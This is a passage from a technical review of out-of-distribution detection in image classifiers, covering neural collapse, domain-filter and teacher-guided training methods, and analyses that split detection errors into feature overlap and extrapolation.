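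The proposed remedy, the domain filter, puts a second network, a frozen DINOv2 model, in front of the classifier. The filter measures the distance in DINOv2's feature space from a new image to its 50th-nearest training image. If that distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the distances among training images, the filter rejects the image as OOD. Otherwise, an ordinary detector decides, using the classifier's own features. On colon tissue, the filter cut the FPR95 of ReAct, a detector that caps large activations, from 61.2% to 0.7% for images from other domains. The FPR95 changed little for unseen tissue classes.

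The filter needs a second model at test time and rejects about 1% of ordinary ID images by design. It also works poorly when the training set is varied. The Rock dataset includes unusual images, such as a marble countertop, that raise the threshold, and FPR95 stayed at 52.5% even with the filter. The filter's success on other datasets shows that DINOv2 features separate domains well, but it is weaker evidence about what the classifier's features lack.

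### Learning from a teacher that has seen many domains

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, describe the same failure geometrically and try to repair it during training. They measured how many directions the features of a ResNet-50 actually use, with the effective rank

r = exp(−Σ_i q_i log q_i)

where q_i is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction. If the variance is spread equally over m directions, r equals m. After cross-entropy training on six classes of colon tissue, r was 5.2 out of a possible 2,048. On six of the eight datasets it was close to the number of classes. Yang and colleagues call this domain-sensitivity collapse, with neural collapse as its extreme case. Critics of cross-entropy want more compact classes, but on this account compactness can go together with losing the information that a detector needs.

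A linear example shows how training can discard directions that don't help predict the label. Let an input be x = y·a + s, where y is the label (+1 or −1), a is a fixed class direction and s is variation unrelated to the label. A linear network computes z = Ax and the logit w·z, and training minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared entries of A and w. The best A responds only to direction a, because the other directions add to the penalty without helping to predict the label. An OOD shift at right angles to a therefore leaves z unchanged. In this example, the weight penalty rather than cross-entropy removes the other directions.

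For deep networks, Yang and colleagues prove that distance and logit scores barely change when the domain changes, provided that ID and OOD features both have little energy (squared length) outside the subspace that separates the classes and look alike inside it. These conditions come close to assuming that ID and OOD features overlap, so the theorem can't establish that they do. In 38 of 40 training runs with cross-entropy, OOD features had more energy outside the class subspace than ID features did, which suggests that the overlap is incomplete.

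Effective rank also fails to predict the easiest and hardest cases. Rock had an r of 308 and kidney tissue had 5.3, both for five classes, so the theory predicts only mild collapse on Rock. Yet *Domain Feature Collapse* reports that the Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 44.2% on Rock and 3.8% on kidney tissue. The comparison is rough, because Rock had only 1,245 training images and its classifier got only 66.5% of the test images right, but a high effective rank is clearly not enough for good detection.

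Teacher-guided training tries to put the missing information back. A frozen DINOv2 model, the teacher, computes a feature vector for each training image. The method subtracts the overall mean and removes the directions in which the class means differ, leaving a residual that reflects domain, style and other variation within classes. The classifier then has to predict the direction of this residual from its own features:

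L = L_CE + λ(1 − cos(h(z), u))

Here L_CE is cross-entropy, u is the teacher's residual, h is a small additional network and λ is 1 in the main experiments. After training, the teacher and h are no longer needed. These are the resulting FPR95 values in per cent, averaged over eight datasets:

| Training | Mahalanobis, other domains | Nearest neighbour, other domains | Mahalanobis, unseen classes |
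|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 25.6 | 35.0 | 70.1 |
| Cross-entropy with teacher | 13.9 | 22.7 | 59.1 |
| Supervised contrastive loss | 32.0 | 44.4 | 80.8 |
| Frozen teacher alone | 1.1 | – | 81.2 |

The supervised contrastive loss pulls images with the same label together and pushes the others apart, so it replaces cross-entropy but still uses labels. It did worse than cross-entropy in all three columns, although it did better on unseen classes with the nearest-neighbour detector (64.7% against 70.3%). This agrees with the claim that labels are the limit. *Domain Feature Collapse* reports a similar result from a similar comparison, but its contrastive network was trained from scratch while its cross-entropy network started from ImageNet weights, so the difference there could come from pretraining.

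The teacher's effect is better evidence, because both networks used cross-entropy and only one also had the teacher's signal. But the teacher, DINOv2, learned without labels and from far more varied images than the classifier did, and the experiment doesn't show which difference matters more. When the classifier started from DINOv2, the teacher lowered the Mahalanobis FPR95 only from 22.3% to 21.5%. The frozen teacher was poor at detecting unseen classes from the same domain, so features learned without the dataset's labels are not sufficient either.

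### Replies from benchmarks and pretraining

Ordinary benchmark results are the simplest evidence against this view. Labels for cats and ships don't require a network to represent house numbers, yet MSP on CIFAR-10 networks reaches an AUROC of about 91% on far-OOD images. The filtering that Pearce and colleagues describe could explain this even if training on these labels doesn't favor such features. Li and colleagues accept that these detectors sometimes do reasonably well, and claim only that errors will remain where the proxy doesn't match the real question. *Domain Feature Collapse* adds that CIFAR and ImageNet classes come from many domains, so training on their labels favors keeping domain features.

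Other factors also affect OOD performance when the labels stay the same. Across the 56 ImageNet networks that Krumpl and colleagues compared, the interaction between network and detector alone explained over 20% of the variance in OOD performance. A strict version of the label argument would leave little room for such differences. However, Dietterich and Guyer gained 13 points by adding 80 training classes, as one would expect if labels limit the features.

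Pretraining weakens the argument most, and Li and colleagues concede that diverse pretraining "softens the misspecification". On ImageNet-OOD, the share of OOD images that MSP accepted fell from 77.4% for a ResNet-50 to 56.2% for the largest DINOv2 model. Networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K did especially well, but ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K. Those networks had already seen the classes meant to be unknown, so their results are weak evidence of how they would handle classes absent from their pretraining data.

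OOD detection remains poor with newer models. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its OOD images from within the ImageNet-1K validation set and tests eight supervised models, including the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3-7B, with 21 post-hoc detectors. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, every combination of model and detector accepted most of the OOD images. For models trained on images with text, using a vocabulary of words for things outside the known classes improved on the best logit-based detector in six of eight cases, by 1.4 to 8.7 points. This supports the view that detectors benefit from information about what might appear outside the known classes.

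*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds to Li and colleagues and describes its finding as complementary to theirs. It traces a failure on one near-OOD benchmark to the OOD set, which included a class the classifier had been trained on. Correcting the protocol raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%, so at least some errors that appear fundamental come from mistakes in the test data.

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compares how well detectors prevent wrong predictions by flagging OOD samples in two clinical tasks that use recordings of electrical brain activity. Detectors based on classifiers did not prevent these errors, as Li and colleagues would expect. Generative methods did, which contradicts their doubts about whether such methods are a principled solution.

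## Are features trained with cross-entropy spread out or collapsed?

Critics of cross-entropy say that it leaves high variance within each class, while researchers studying neural collapse report that it drives this variance towards zero. These descriptions mostly concern different quantities, images and stages of training, so they conflict less than they seem to.

### The four properties of neural collapse

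In *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) gave the name "neural collapse" to four changes they observed in image classifiers late in training. Let μ_c be the mean feature vector of class c and μ_G the mean over all classes.

- NC1, variability collapse: the feature vectors of each class shrink towards their class mean.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex ETF: the centred means μ_c − μ_G approach equal lengths and equal, maximally wide angles.
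- NC3, self-duality: the weight vector of each class comes to point in the same direction as its centred mean.
- NC4, nearest class centre: the network comes to predict whichever class has the closest mean.

In a simplex ETF, three class means form an equilateral triangle and four form a tetrahedron. Ten class means need nine dimensions, with an angle of 96° between each pair. A thousand need 999 dimensions, so a ResNet-18, which has 512 features, cannot reach NC2 on ImageNet-1K.

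NC1 matters most here, and the other properties partly depend on it. Papyan and colleagues prove that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 if the final layer has the largest possible margin, which gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches when the features are fixed. They also show that if features are class means of limited length plus a little Gaussian noise, arranging the means as a simplex ETF gives the fewest errors.

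### What NC1 measures

The usual measure of variability collapse is

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / K

Σ_W is the within-class covariance, the average of (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ over all images. Σ_B is the between-class covariance, the average of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ over the classes. † is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is not zero and gives zero in the others. Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries.

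With one feature and two classes, the matrices are single numbers. If the class means are −4 and 4 and each class has variance 1, then Σ_B is 16 and NC1 is (1/16)/2, or 0.031. If the means move to −8 and 8 and the variance rises to 2, NC1 falls to (2/64)/2, or 0.016. The features are then more collapsed as measured by NC1, even though the variance within each class has doubled.

Papyan and colleagues formally define NC1 as Σ_W → 0, which describes absolute spread, but their plots show the ratio of within-class to between-class variation. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) distinguishes the two and treats relative variance as more meaningful. The distinction matters for cross-entropy because longer feature vectors can lower the loss, so a class can spread out in absolute terms while becoming more compact relative to its distance from the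 others.

Σ_B is zero in every direction in which the class means do not differ, and so is its pseudo-inverse, so NC1 does not depend on how much a class varies there. With ten classes and 512 features, NC1 leaves out 503 directions. Suppose the class means are (−4, 0) and (4, 0), with variance 1 along the first axis and 25 along the second. NC1 is still 0.031, although each class's standard deviation is five times as large along the second axis as along the first.

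Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, used a ratio that includes all directions:

V = average of ||z − μ_c||² / average of ||μ_c − μ_G||²

In the streak example, V is 26/16, or 1.6, but it would be 0.06 without the second axis. Features can therefore have a low NC1 without forming the tight clusters that help a density score.

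### Training far beyond zero error

Papyan and colleagues measured networks in what they call the terminal phase of training, which begins when the network classifies essentially every training image correctly. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, for 350 epochs (300 on ImageNet). They minimised cross-entropy using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with weight decay and no data augmentation. Each dataset had the same number of images in every class, and they cut ImageNet to 600 per class.

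NC1, measured on the training images, kept falling well into the terminal phase of training. The class means and weight vectors also moved towards a simplex ETF. Both results are hard to reconcile with the claim that cross-entropy leaves classes spread out. The features also contracted far sooner than the earlier calculation for a single feature vector suggests, since 350 epochs on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 amount to only about 137,000 steps.

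However, the ImageNet networks were less accurate than those that most people deploy. The ResNet-152 finished with 64.5% test accuracy, whereas the standard ResNet-50 in the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues reached 76%. During the terminal phase of training, accuracy usually rose a little on the smaller datasets, but on ImageNet it fell from 65.4% to 64.5% for the ResNet-152 and from 65.0% to 62.4% for the DenseNet. Someone who stopped training at the best validation accuracy might therefore never see the later stages of collapse on ImageNet.

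### What weight decay contributes

Most theory of neural collapse uses the unconstrained features model, which, much like the theorem of Pearce and colleagues, treats each feature vector as a free variable. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) cites a proof that, in certain cases, every global minimum of cross-entropy with weight decay in this model is collapsed. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) does not assume free features and gives conditions under which training a particular architecture leads to NC1. It also shows that NC1 and vanishing test error can occur together for some well-separated data distributions.

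*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out that if weight decay applies only to the final layer, the network can keep lowering its loss without collapsing. Multiplying all features by 10 and dividing the final weights by 5 doubles every logit and cuts the penalty to a twenty-fifth. The cross-entropy also falls for examples the network already classifies correctly. NC1 does not change, because the spread within classes and the distances between them grow by the same factor. Penalising the features too, or the earlier weights that produce them, counteracts this because larger features then add to the penalty.

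In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how weight decay affects collapse in about 3,900 training runs. Most used a small ResNet or VGG on MNIST, Fashion MNIST or CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Stronger weight decay led to stronger collapse, and the collapse metrics did not fall properly without it. They leave open whether collapse would eventually occur without weight decay if training never ended. Other researchers have proved that it would in a simplified model.

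Part of the reason is that plain gradient descent on cross-entropy never changes the sum of the class weight vectors, but in a simplex ETF that sum is zero. For an image with label y, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight vector w_c is (p_c − 1)z if c = y and p_c z otherwise. These gradients add up to zero over the classes because the probabilities add up to one. Weight decay therefore has to remove whatever sum the random initial weights had. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the sum halves about every 14,000 steps.

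Adaptive optimisers such as Adam and AdamW rescale each entry of the gradient, and the cancellation fails. Gradients of −0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 add up to zero, for example, but their signs add up to 1. Adam includes the weight decay in the gradient before rescaling it, while AdamW applies the decay separately. Zhao and colleagues found that this detail changes the outcome. For a small ResNet on Fashion MNIST, the final values were as follows, where NC2 measures the distance from a simplex ETF and lower values mean more collapse:

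| Optimiser | NC1 | Change in NC1 since the start | NC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 | −99.3% | 0.29 |
| SGD with separate decay | 0.26 | −96.3% | 0.46 |
| Adam | 0.04 | −99.5% | 0.29 |
| AdamW | 0.20 | −97.2% | 0.54 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that AdamW does not produce neural collapse. This is fair under the full definition, since the sum of the weight vectors grew during training instead of vanishing. But calling the AdamW features spread out would be misleading. If ten classes form an ideal simplex ETF and each is equally spread in all nine directions, any two class means are about 9.5 standard deviations apart when NC1 is 0.20 and about 19 when it is 0.05. In practice NC1 levels off above zero, and there is no agreed value below which features count as collapsed.

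A low cross-entropy loss does not by itself determine how far the features collapse either. Two runs by Zhao and colleagues differed only in momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next. They reached almost the same training loss but clearly different collapse metrics. This supports the critics to some extent, because much of the collapse depended on the optimiser and the weight decay.

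### Images the network has not seen

The case for collapse is much weaker on new images from the training classes. Hui and colleagues call it strong test collapse when the features of every test image land on the mean of its correct class, and weak test collapse when they land on one of K points, possibly the wrong one. Strong collapse can't realistically hold for training sets of every size, because a network trained on ten images would then already have features good enough for the best possible classifier.

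They trained ResNets, DenseNets and VGGs with cross-entropy on five small datasets until the training loss was below 0.00001. The ratio V was much higher on test images than on training images throughout, and it did not become negligible on the test images of any dataset. On CIFAR-10, they also checked for weak collapse by grouping the test features into ten clusters, and the spread remained. Even the training features did not always collapse, as the VGGs kept noticeable spread on CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

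As Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the spread V fell on the test images but rose on the training images. They stopped each run at the same small loss and expect the training spread to vanish for every training set size if training continues forever. Still, at any practical stopping point, a network with more collapsed training features can have more spread-out test features.

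Other researchers say they do see collapse on test data, but "at a much slower rate" (AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks*, 2022, an interview about later work by Papyan's group). The disagreement seems to be partly about words, because a slow decline that levels off can be called either partial collapse or a failure to collapse. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, notes that one published value for test images was similar to the value for a ResNet-152 on its own ImageNet training images. It concludes that collapse on test data depends entirely on the dataset.

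For OOD detection, the spread of test features matters more than that of training features, because a detector has to accept new ID images. Suppose that along some direction, a class's features have the same mean in training and test, but a standard deviation of 0.1 in training and 1 in test. A threshold that accepts 95% of the training images would reject 84% of the test images. Setting the threshold on held-out images avoids this but loses most of the benefit of the tight training clusters.

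### Many classes, augmentation and early stopping

Full collapse also needs training conditions that practitioners often avoid. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) notes that strong augmentation often keeps a network from reaching the terminal phase of training, and that the settings needed to reach it may differ from those that give the best validation accuracy.

In *Hypernym Bias* (2025), the features of a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet without augmentation collapsed only moderately on the training images and did not collapse on the validation images. When training included images flipped left to right, the network never reached 100% training accuracy, and its features did not collapse on the training images either. The paper predicts that a larger network would collapse fully with longer training.

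*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) measured the spread of each ImageNet class relative to the length of its mean feature vector. The average ratio was about 0.33, which is clearly not zero, though it is not directly comparable with NC1, which depends on the distance between class means. The paper attributes the remaining spread partly to the dataset's difficulty and partly to early stopping. Data properties also matter in earlier layers, where *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) cites effects of class count, image resolution and augmentation.

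*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* goes further and argues that inspections of feature layers in deep networks do not support the neural collapse hypothesis. This claim is too strong in general, given the measurements on small datasets, but it fits the ImageNet results better.

There is little evidence about large recent models. Developers usually train vision transformers with AdamW and heavy augmentation, and both worked against full collapse in the experiments above. But those experiments used small networks or older convolutional ones, so they are weak evidence of how compact a large transformer's features are.

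### Why plots do not settle the question

Many papers support their claims about compactness with two-dimensional plots. Networks with only two features, like those behind the early MNIST plots, cannot form a simplex ETF for ten digits, so their plots can never show full neural collapse. A plot of two directions chosen from 512 omits the other 510, where the classes may be spread out even if they look compact in the plot.

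t-SNE and UMAP use all the features, but they mainly preserve which points are neighbours. t-SNE first computes how similar point j is to point i, in proportion to

exp(−||z_i − z_j||² / 2σ_i²)

t-SNE chooses the width σ_i separately for each point, so that every point has effectively the same number of neighbours. If all distances within a class shrink by a factor of ten and the other classes are far away, the widths shrink by the same factor, so the similarities and the plot stay nearly the same. Tight and loose classes can therefore look equally compact. UMAP also adapts to the local density of points.

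*Hypernym Bias* shows that UMAP plots can exaggerate collapse. In its plots of ImageNet features, the classes looked fully collapsed, as if all information about their relationships had been lost, but numerical metrics showed only moderate collapse. When the researchers plotted just the class centres, related classes were still grouped together at the end of training. A plot can suggest that classes are separable, but compactness has to be measured in the original feature space.

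### When each description is right

Collapse describes training features well when the dataset is small and balanced, the network trains far beyond zero error with suitable weight decay, and spread is measured relative to the distance between classes. The claim that cross-entropy leaves high within-class variance is wrong for such networks, but more accurate for test images, for ImageNet networks with ordinary training, and early in training, before the classes have separated. Absolute variance can also be high in a network where the relative measure, NC1, is close to zero.

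The original complaint from face recognition still holds, but for a different reason. It concerned people outside the training set, and the definition of neural collapse does not require the features of two photographs of a new person to be close together. OOD detection has the same problem, because the four properties do not determine where the features of images from unknown classes lie.

### Where OOD features fall

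Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) proposed a fifth property, NC5, in *NECO* to fill this gap. They suggest that as training continues, the mean of the OOD features becomes orthogonal to the mean of every ID class. They trained a ResNet-18 for 350 epochs and a vision transformer for 6,000 steps on CIFAR-10, and regularly computed the average absolute cosine between the ID class means and the OOD mean. With CIFAR-100 and SVHN as OOD data, this average was low for both networks and tended to fall during training.

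NC5 concerns the mean of the OOD features, and individual images can behave differently. Suppose the ID class means are (4, 0) and (−4, 0), and half the OOD features are at (4, 1) and half at (−4, 1). Their mean is (0, 1), which is orthogonal to both class means, although every OOD feature is close to an ID cluster. This cancellation requires negative values, so it cannot occur in a ResNet-18, whose features are never negative. Even there, a minority of OOD images could fall on the ID clusters while the average cosine stays small.

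The NECO score applies the idea to single images. It finds the main directions of variation among the ID training features and computes

NECO(x) = ||Pz|| / ||z||

where Pz is the part of z that lies in those directions. A low score marks an image as OOD. In the earlier example with clusters at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the main direction is the first axis. The point (3, 6), beside a cluster, scores 0.45, so NECO can flag it even though MSP accepts it. The point (8, 0), beyond the cluster, scores 1, the same as the cluster's centre, because the score ignores length within the subspace.

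Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, use the weight vectors as reference points instead. They prove that under NC1 and NC3, each centred training feature z − μ_G becomes a multiple of its class's weight vector. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the centred features of new ID images had a higher average cosine with the predicted class's weight vector than those of SVHN images, and this difference appeared early in training. At epoch 50 their detector reached an AUROC of 94.4%, against 91.3% for MSP, so some of the geometry is useful long before the features collapse. According to the supplement to the 2025 conference version, the CIFAR-10 classifier in their feature plots was trained for only 100 epochs.

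Their full score is

||w_c|| cos(w_c, z − μ_G) + α ||z||_1

where c is the predicted class, ||z||_1 is the sum of the absolute values of the features, and α is a small constant chosen with artificial noise images. The second term is there because clustering is weaker in some networks, including a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Liu and Qin argue that ID features must move away from the origin to form a simplex ETF, while nothing in training pushes OOD features outwards. This is plausible, but it does not follow from neural collapse, and Rabinowitz and colleagues found no consistent difference in feature norm across large pretrained networks.

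On ImageNet-1K, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EPA*, tested how much the angle between a feature vector and the ID subspace adds to the softmax probabilities. A small angle means that the vector lies mostly within the subspace. Their EPA score adds a multiple of this angle to the entropy. These are AUROCs in per cent, averaged over two convolutional networks and a Swin transformer:

| OOD dataset | Angle alone | Entropy alone | EPA |
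|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 89.8 | 88.0 | 93.6 |
| Textures | 96.5 | 83.1 | 96.7 |
| iNaturalist | 90.7 | 91.0 | 95.0 |
| ImageNet-O | 86.6 | 67.8 | 85.6 |

The angle helps most on Textures and ImageNet-O, so many of these OOD images must differ from ID images in directions that the softmax probabilities do not reflect. This agrees with what Yang and colleagues found outside the class subspace. But these results require only that ID features lie mostly in a subspace, and the classes could be widely spread within it. For the Swin transformer, Zhang, Chen and colleagues used a subspace of 512 dimensions, about half as many as a simplex ETF with 1,000 classes would span. EPA's success is therefore weak evidence that the features have collapsed.

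The position of OOD features also depends on how the network was trained. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, plotted CIFAR-10 features after outlier exposure. The features of SVHN images, which were not among the training outliers, moved further from the ID classes and became more clustered. But they lay almost entirely in the same subspace as the ID features, so a score based only on the angle to that subspace does little to distinguish them.

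## Do overconfident errors come from extrapolation or from overlapping features?

A classifier can be overconfident on an OOD image because it extrapolates, when the image's feature vector lies outside the training clusters, or because features overlap, when ID images have the same feature vector. Bounded class regions or a distance score could catch errors from extrapolation, but errors from overlap could only be reduced by using different features.

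Overlap is usually a matter of degree. Let p_in(z) and p_out(z) be the densities of ID and OOD feature vectors. The best possible score is the ratio p_out(z) / p_in(z), and its AUROC is the maximum for any detector that uses only z. Overlap accounts for the difference between this maximum and 100%. For a single normally distributed feature, the maximum is 76% when the ID and OOD means are one standard deviation apart, 92% at two, and 98% at three. A detector normally has no OOD data from which to learn p_out, so its AUROC can be well below the maximum even when the features barely overlap.

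### Subtracting one score from another

Pearce and colleagues estimated how much each failure contributes by comparing several scores on the same networks. They trained each ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on one of five datasets (MNIST, Fashion MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100) and used the other four as OOD data.

They start from the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which can fail for a purely numerical reason they call saturation. If the top logit of a two-class network leads by 20 for one image and by 30 for another, a computer working with about seven digits rounds both confidences to exactly 1 and cannot rank the images. The rescaled entropy score multiplies the feature vector by 0.1 before softmax, so the leads shrink to 2 and 3 and the confidences become 0.88 and 0.95. They treat any gain in AUROC over plain entropy as performance lost to saturation.

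The density score uses a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training features, with as many Gaussians as classes. It rates an image as more OOD-like when the density at its feature vector is lower. Because the density score can flag points that entropy accepts even though they lie outside the clusters, its improvement over rescaled entropy counts as the error due to extrapolation. The remaining gap to 100% counts as the error due to overlap.

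The results are in per cent and percentage points. Plain and rescaled entropy share a column because they gave the same AUROC on every dataset.

| Training data | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density | Extrapolation and label ambiguity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion MNIST | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
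| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The CIFAR-10 overlap printed as 0.7 in the paper should be 10.7, because 100 − 89.3 is 10.7 and only that value gives the printed mean of 7.4. The original table's caption also gives saturation as the main cause of failure in standard training, but the table shows no harm from saturation.

Pearce and colleagues conclude that overlap does more damage than extrapolation, which they believe goes against common intuition in the field. This is true on average, but for networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, extrapolation did about six times as much damage as overlap. For SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, overlap caused an average loss of 11.7 points, compared with 2.6 for extrapolation. A density score therefore removed most of the errors for networks trained on simple greyscale pictures, but few for networks trained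 on colour photographs.

The extrapolation column also includes the effect of label ambiguity, because a confidence threshold that accepts ambiguous training images also accepts more OOD images. The density score avoids this problem because it accepts any region with many training features, regardless of confidence. Extrapolation itself may therefore account for less than 4.2 points.

Features can also overlap when images look nothing like the training classes. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three classes of Fashion MNIST, one of them ankle boots, and showed it handwritten digits. The network consistently gave the digits the features of ankle boots and classified them as boots with high confidence.

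### How much of the remainder is overlap?

The last step of the subtraction assumes that the Gaussian mixture fits the training features well. If it fits poorly, the density score misses OOD images that a better score could catch, and the method counts them as overlap. Pearce and colleagues also tried kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every training point, and found that it always did worse. If they had used it for the table, the overlap values would have been larger even though the features were the same.

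They chose the mixture's number of Gaussians, covariance shape and amount of regularisation to maximise its AUROC on the OOD data. A deployed detector could not be tuned this way, so the density column overstates what a practical distance score would achieve. But even a tuned score on z cannot exceed the ceiling, so the 7.4 points are an upper limit on overlap, apart from sampling error.

Even with a perfect density model, the subtraction would overestimate overlap. In the earlier example with ID values centred on 0 and OOD values centred on 2, the true ID density gave an AUROC of 85.5%, while the best possible score reached 92.1%. We would therefore attribute 14.5 points to overlap when only 7.9 are unavoidable. The other 6.6 are lost because the ID density contains no information about which side of the ID data the OOD values are on.

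Li and colleagues found a case in a real network where a better fit made detection worse. They modelled the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 with one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance matrix, the model used by the Mahalanobis detector. As they moved the covariance matrix towards the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, the fit to ID data got steadily worse and the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Pearce and colleagues may therefore be attributing to overlap some error that comes from the density score, so their ranking of the two causes is less secure than it appears from the averages.

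### An oracle that has seen the OOD data

A more direct test is to train a classifier on both ID and OOD features and see whether it can separate them. Li and colleagues did this in 2025 with two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet-1K. For each network and each of three OOD datasets (ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist), they trained a linear classifier to distinguish ID from OOD features, then tested it on held-out images of both kinds. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from OOD examples that a real detector wouldn't have.

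They used the oracle to split the error of the Mahalanobis detector into parts:

1 − A_M = (1 − A_O) + (A_P − A_M) + (A_O − A_P)

A_M is the detector's ordinary AUROC and A_O is the oracle's. A_P is the detector's AUROC when it uses only some directions. To select them, Li and colleagues computed the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features, tried keeping the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, and used the number that gave the highest AUROC. They attribute 1 − A_O to indistinguishable features, A_P − A_M to irrelevant features, and the remaining A_O − A_P to everything else.

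Irrelevant features can make OOD detection much worse. Suppose ID features are standard normal in each of 512 directions, and OOD features differ only by a shift of three standard deviations along one direction. The Mahalanobis distance along that direction alone has an AUROC of 96.7%. Over all 512 directions, its AUROC drops to about 58%, because random variation in the other 511 obscures the shift. A linear classifier trained on both groups can ignore those directions and reach 98.3%. Using the split by Li and colleagues, we would attribute about 39 points of error to irrelevant features and fewer than 2 to indistinguishable ones. If we instead subtracted a density score, as Pearce and colleagues did, we would attribute all 42 points to overlap.

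In the ImageNet networks, selecting directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap to the oracle. Li and colleagues chart the oracle's results for each dataset but don't print the values. They report that even the oracle could not clearly separate ID and OOD images on the challenging datasets, while irrelevant features caused a significant amount of the error on iNaturalist and Textures.

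A real detector cannot select directions this way, because the best directions depend on the OOD dataset. Li and colleagues also tested two detectors, relative Mahalanobis and ViM, that try to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using ID data alone. On ImageNet-OOD, these detectors gave the transformers little or no improvement over the plain Mahalanobis distance, and sometimes did worse.

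However, calling the discarded directions "irrelevant" may be too strong. The procedure keeps the directions in which features vary most, which are not necessarily the ones that best separate ID from OOD. The Mahalanobis distance gives extra weight to directions with little variation, so dropping these could help even without any knowledge of the OOD data. The experiment with the identity matrix supports this, since that change also reduces their weight. An ordinary detector may therefore be able to gain some of the 10 points.

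### What a linear oracle can and cannot show

If a linear oracle separates held-out ID and OOD images well, their features do not overlap much. Poor separation is harder to interpret, because a linear classifier can only divide feature space with one flat surface, and a curved one might separate the features better. Li and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they call 1 − A_O an error that no feature-based method can remove.

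The linear oracle's error is only an upper limit on overlap, as is the remainder left by the density score. For example, if two ID clusters are centred on (3, 0) and (−3, 0) and the OOD features are gathered around the origin, the oracle's AUROC is 50%. In any direction, either half the ID features score higher than the OOD features and half score lower, or the two groups are mixed evenly. A distance score separates the groups almost perfectly, and so does MSP, because the origin lies on the decision boundary. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a linear classifier has far more ways to separate the groups, so its limit is probably tighter than in this example.

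A good oracle score does not mean that the network represents the unfamiliar classes, because the oracle might separate the two datasets by photographic style or image quality rather than by the objects in them. The score also applies only to the OOD dataset tested. Errors in the test data matter too, because an image labeled OOD that actually shows a known class should have ID features. *Decodable but Not Detectable* found this fault in a near-OOD benchmark.

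### Dogs with the features of cats

To show overlap in a simple case, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then used dogs as the OOD class. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the dog features covered almost the same area as the cat features. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

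Overlap is a plausible explanation. A network can tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck by its fur, ears and four legs, all of which dogs also have. Training on these labels did not require the network to learn the finer differences between cats and dogs. But the plot shows only two of 512 directions, and according to the paper's analysis, a poor Mahalanobis score can come from irrelevant features. An oracle trained on this network's cat and dog features would show whether they overlap, but Li and colleagues describe no such test for this network.

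In a second small experiment, they trained a LeNet-5 on cars and trucks and again used dogs as OOD images. The network classified many dogs as trucks, with confidences that looked the same as those for real trucks, so a score based on confidence alone could not separate these dogs from real trucks. This doesn't show that dog and truck features overlap, because a point far to the side of the truck cluster can have the same confidence as a point inside it.

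### What pretraining changes

Pearce and colleagues repeated their breakdown with an EfficientNet-B1, pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on satellite images, slides of colorectal tissue, pets, flowers or bean leaves. Each dataset again served as OOD data for the other four. Nearly all the error disappeared:

| Network | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, rescaled entropy | AUROC, density |
|---|---|---|---|
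| ResNet-18, trained from scratch | 88.4 | 88.4 | 92.6 |
| EfficientNet-B1, pretrained | 99.5 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

In the pretrained network, saturation lowered the score by 0.3 points, extrapolation with label ambiguity by 0.2, and overlap by 0.0 after rounding. Pearce and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining largely removes overlap.

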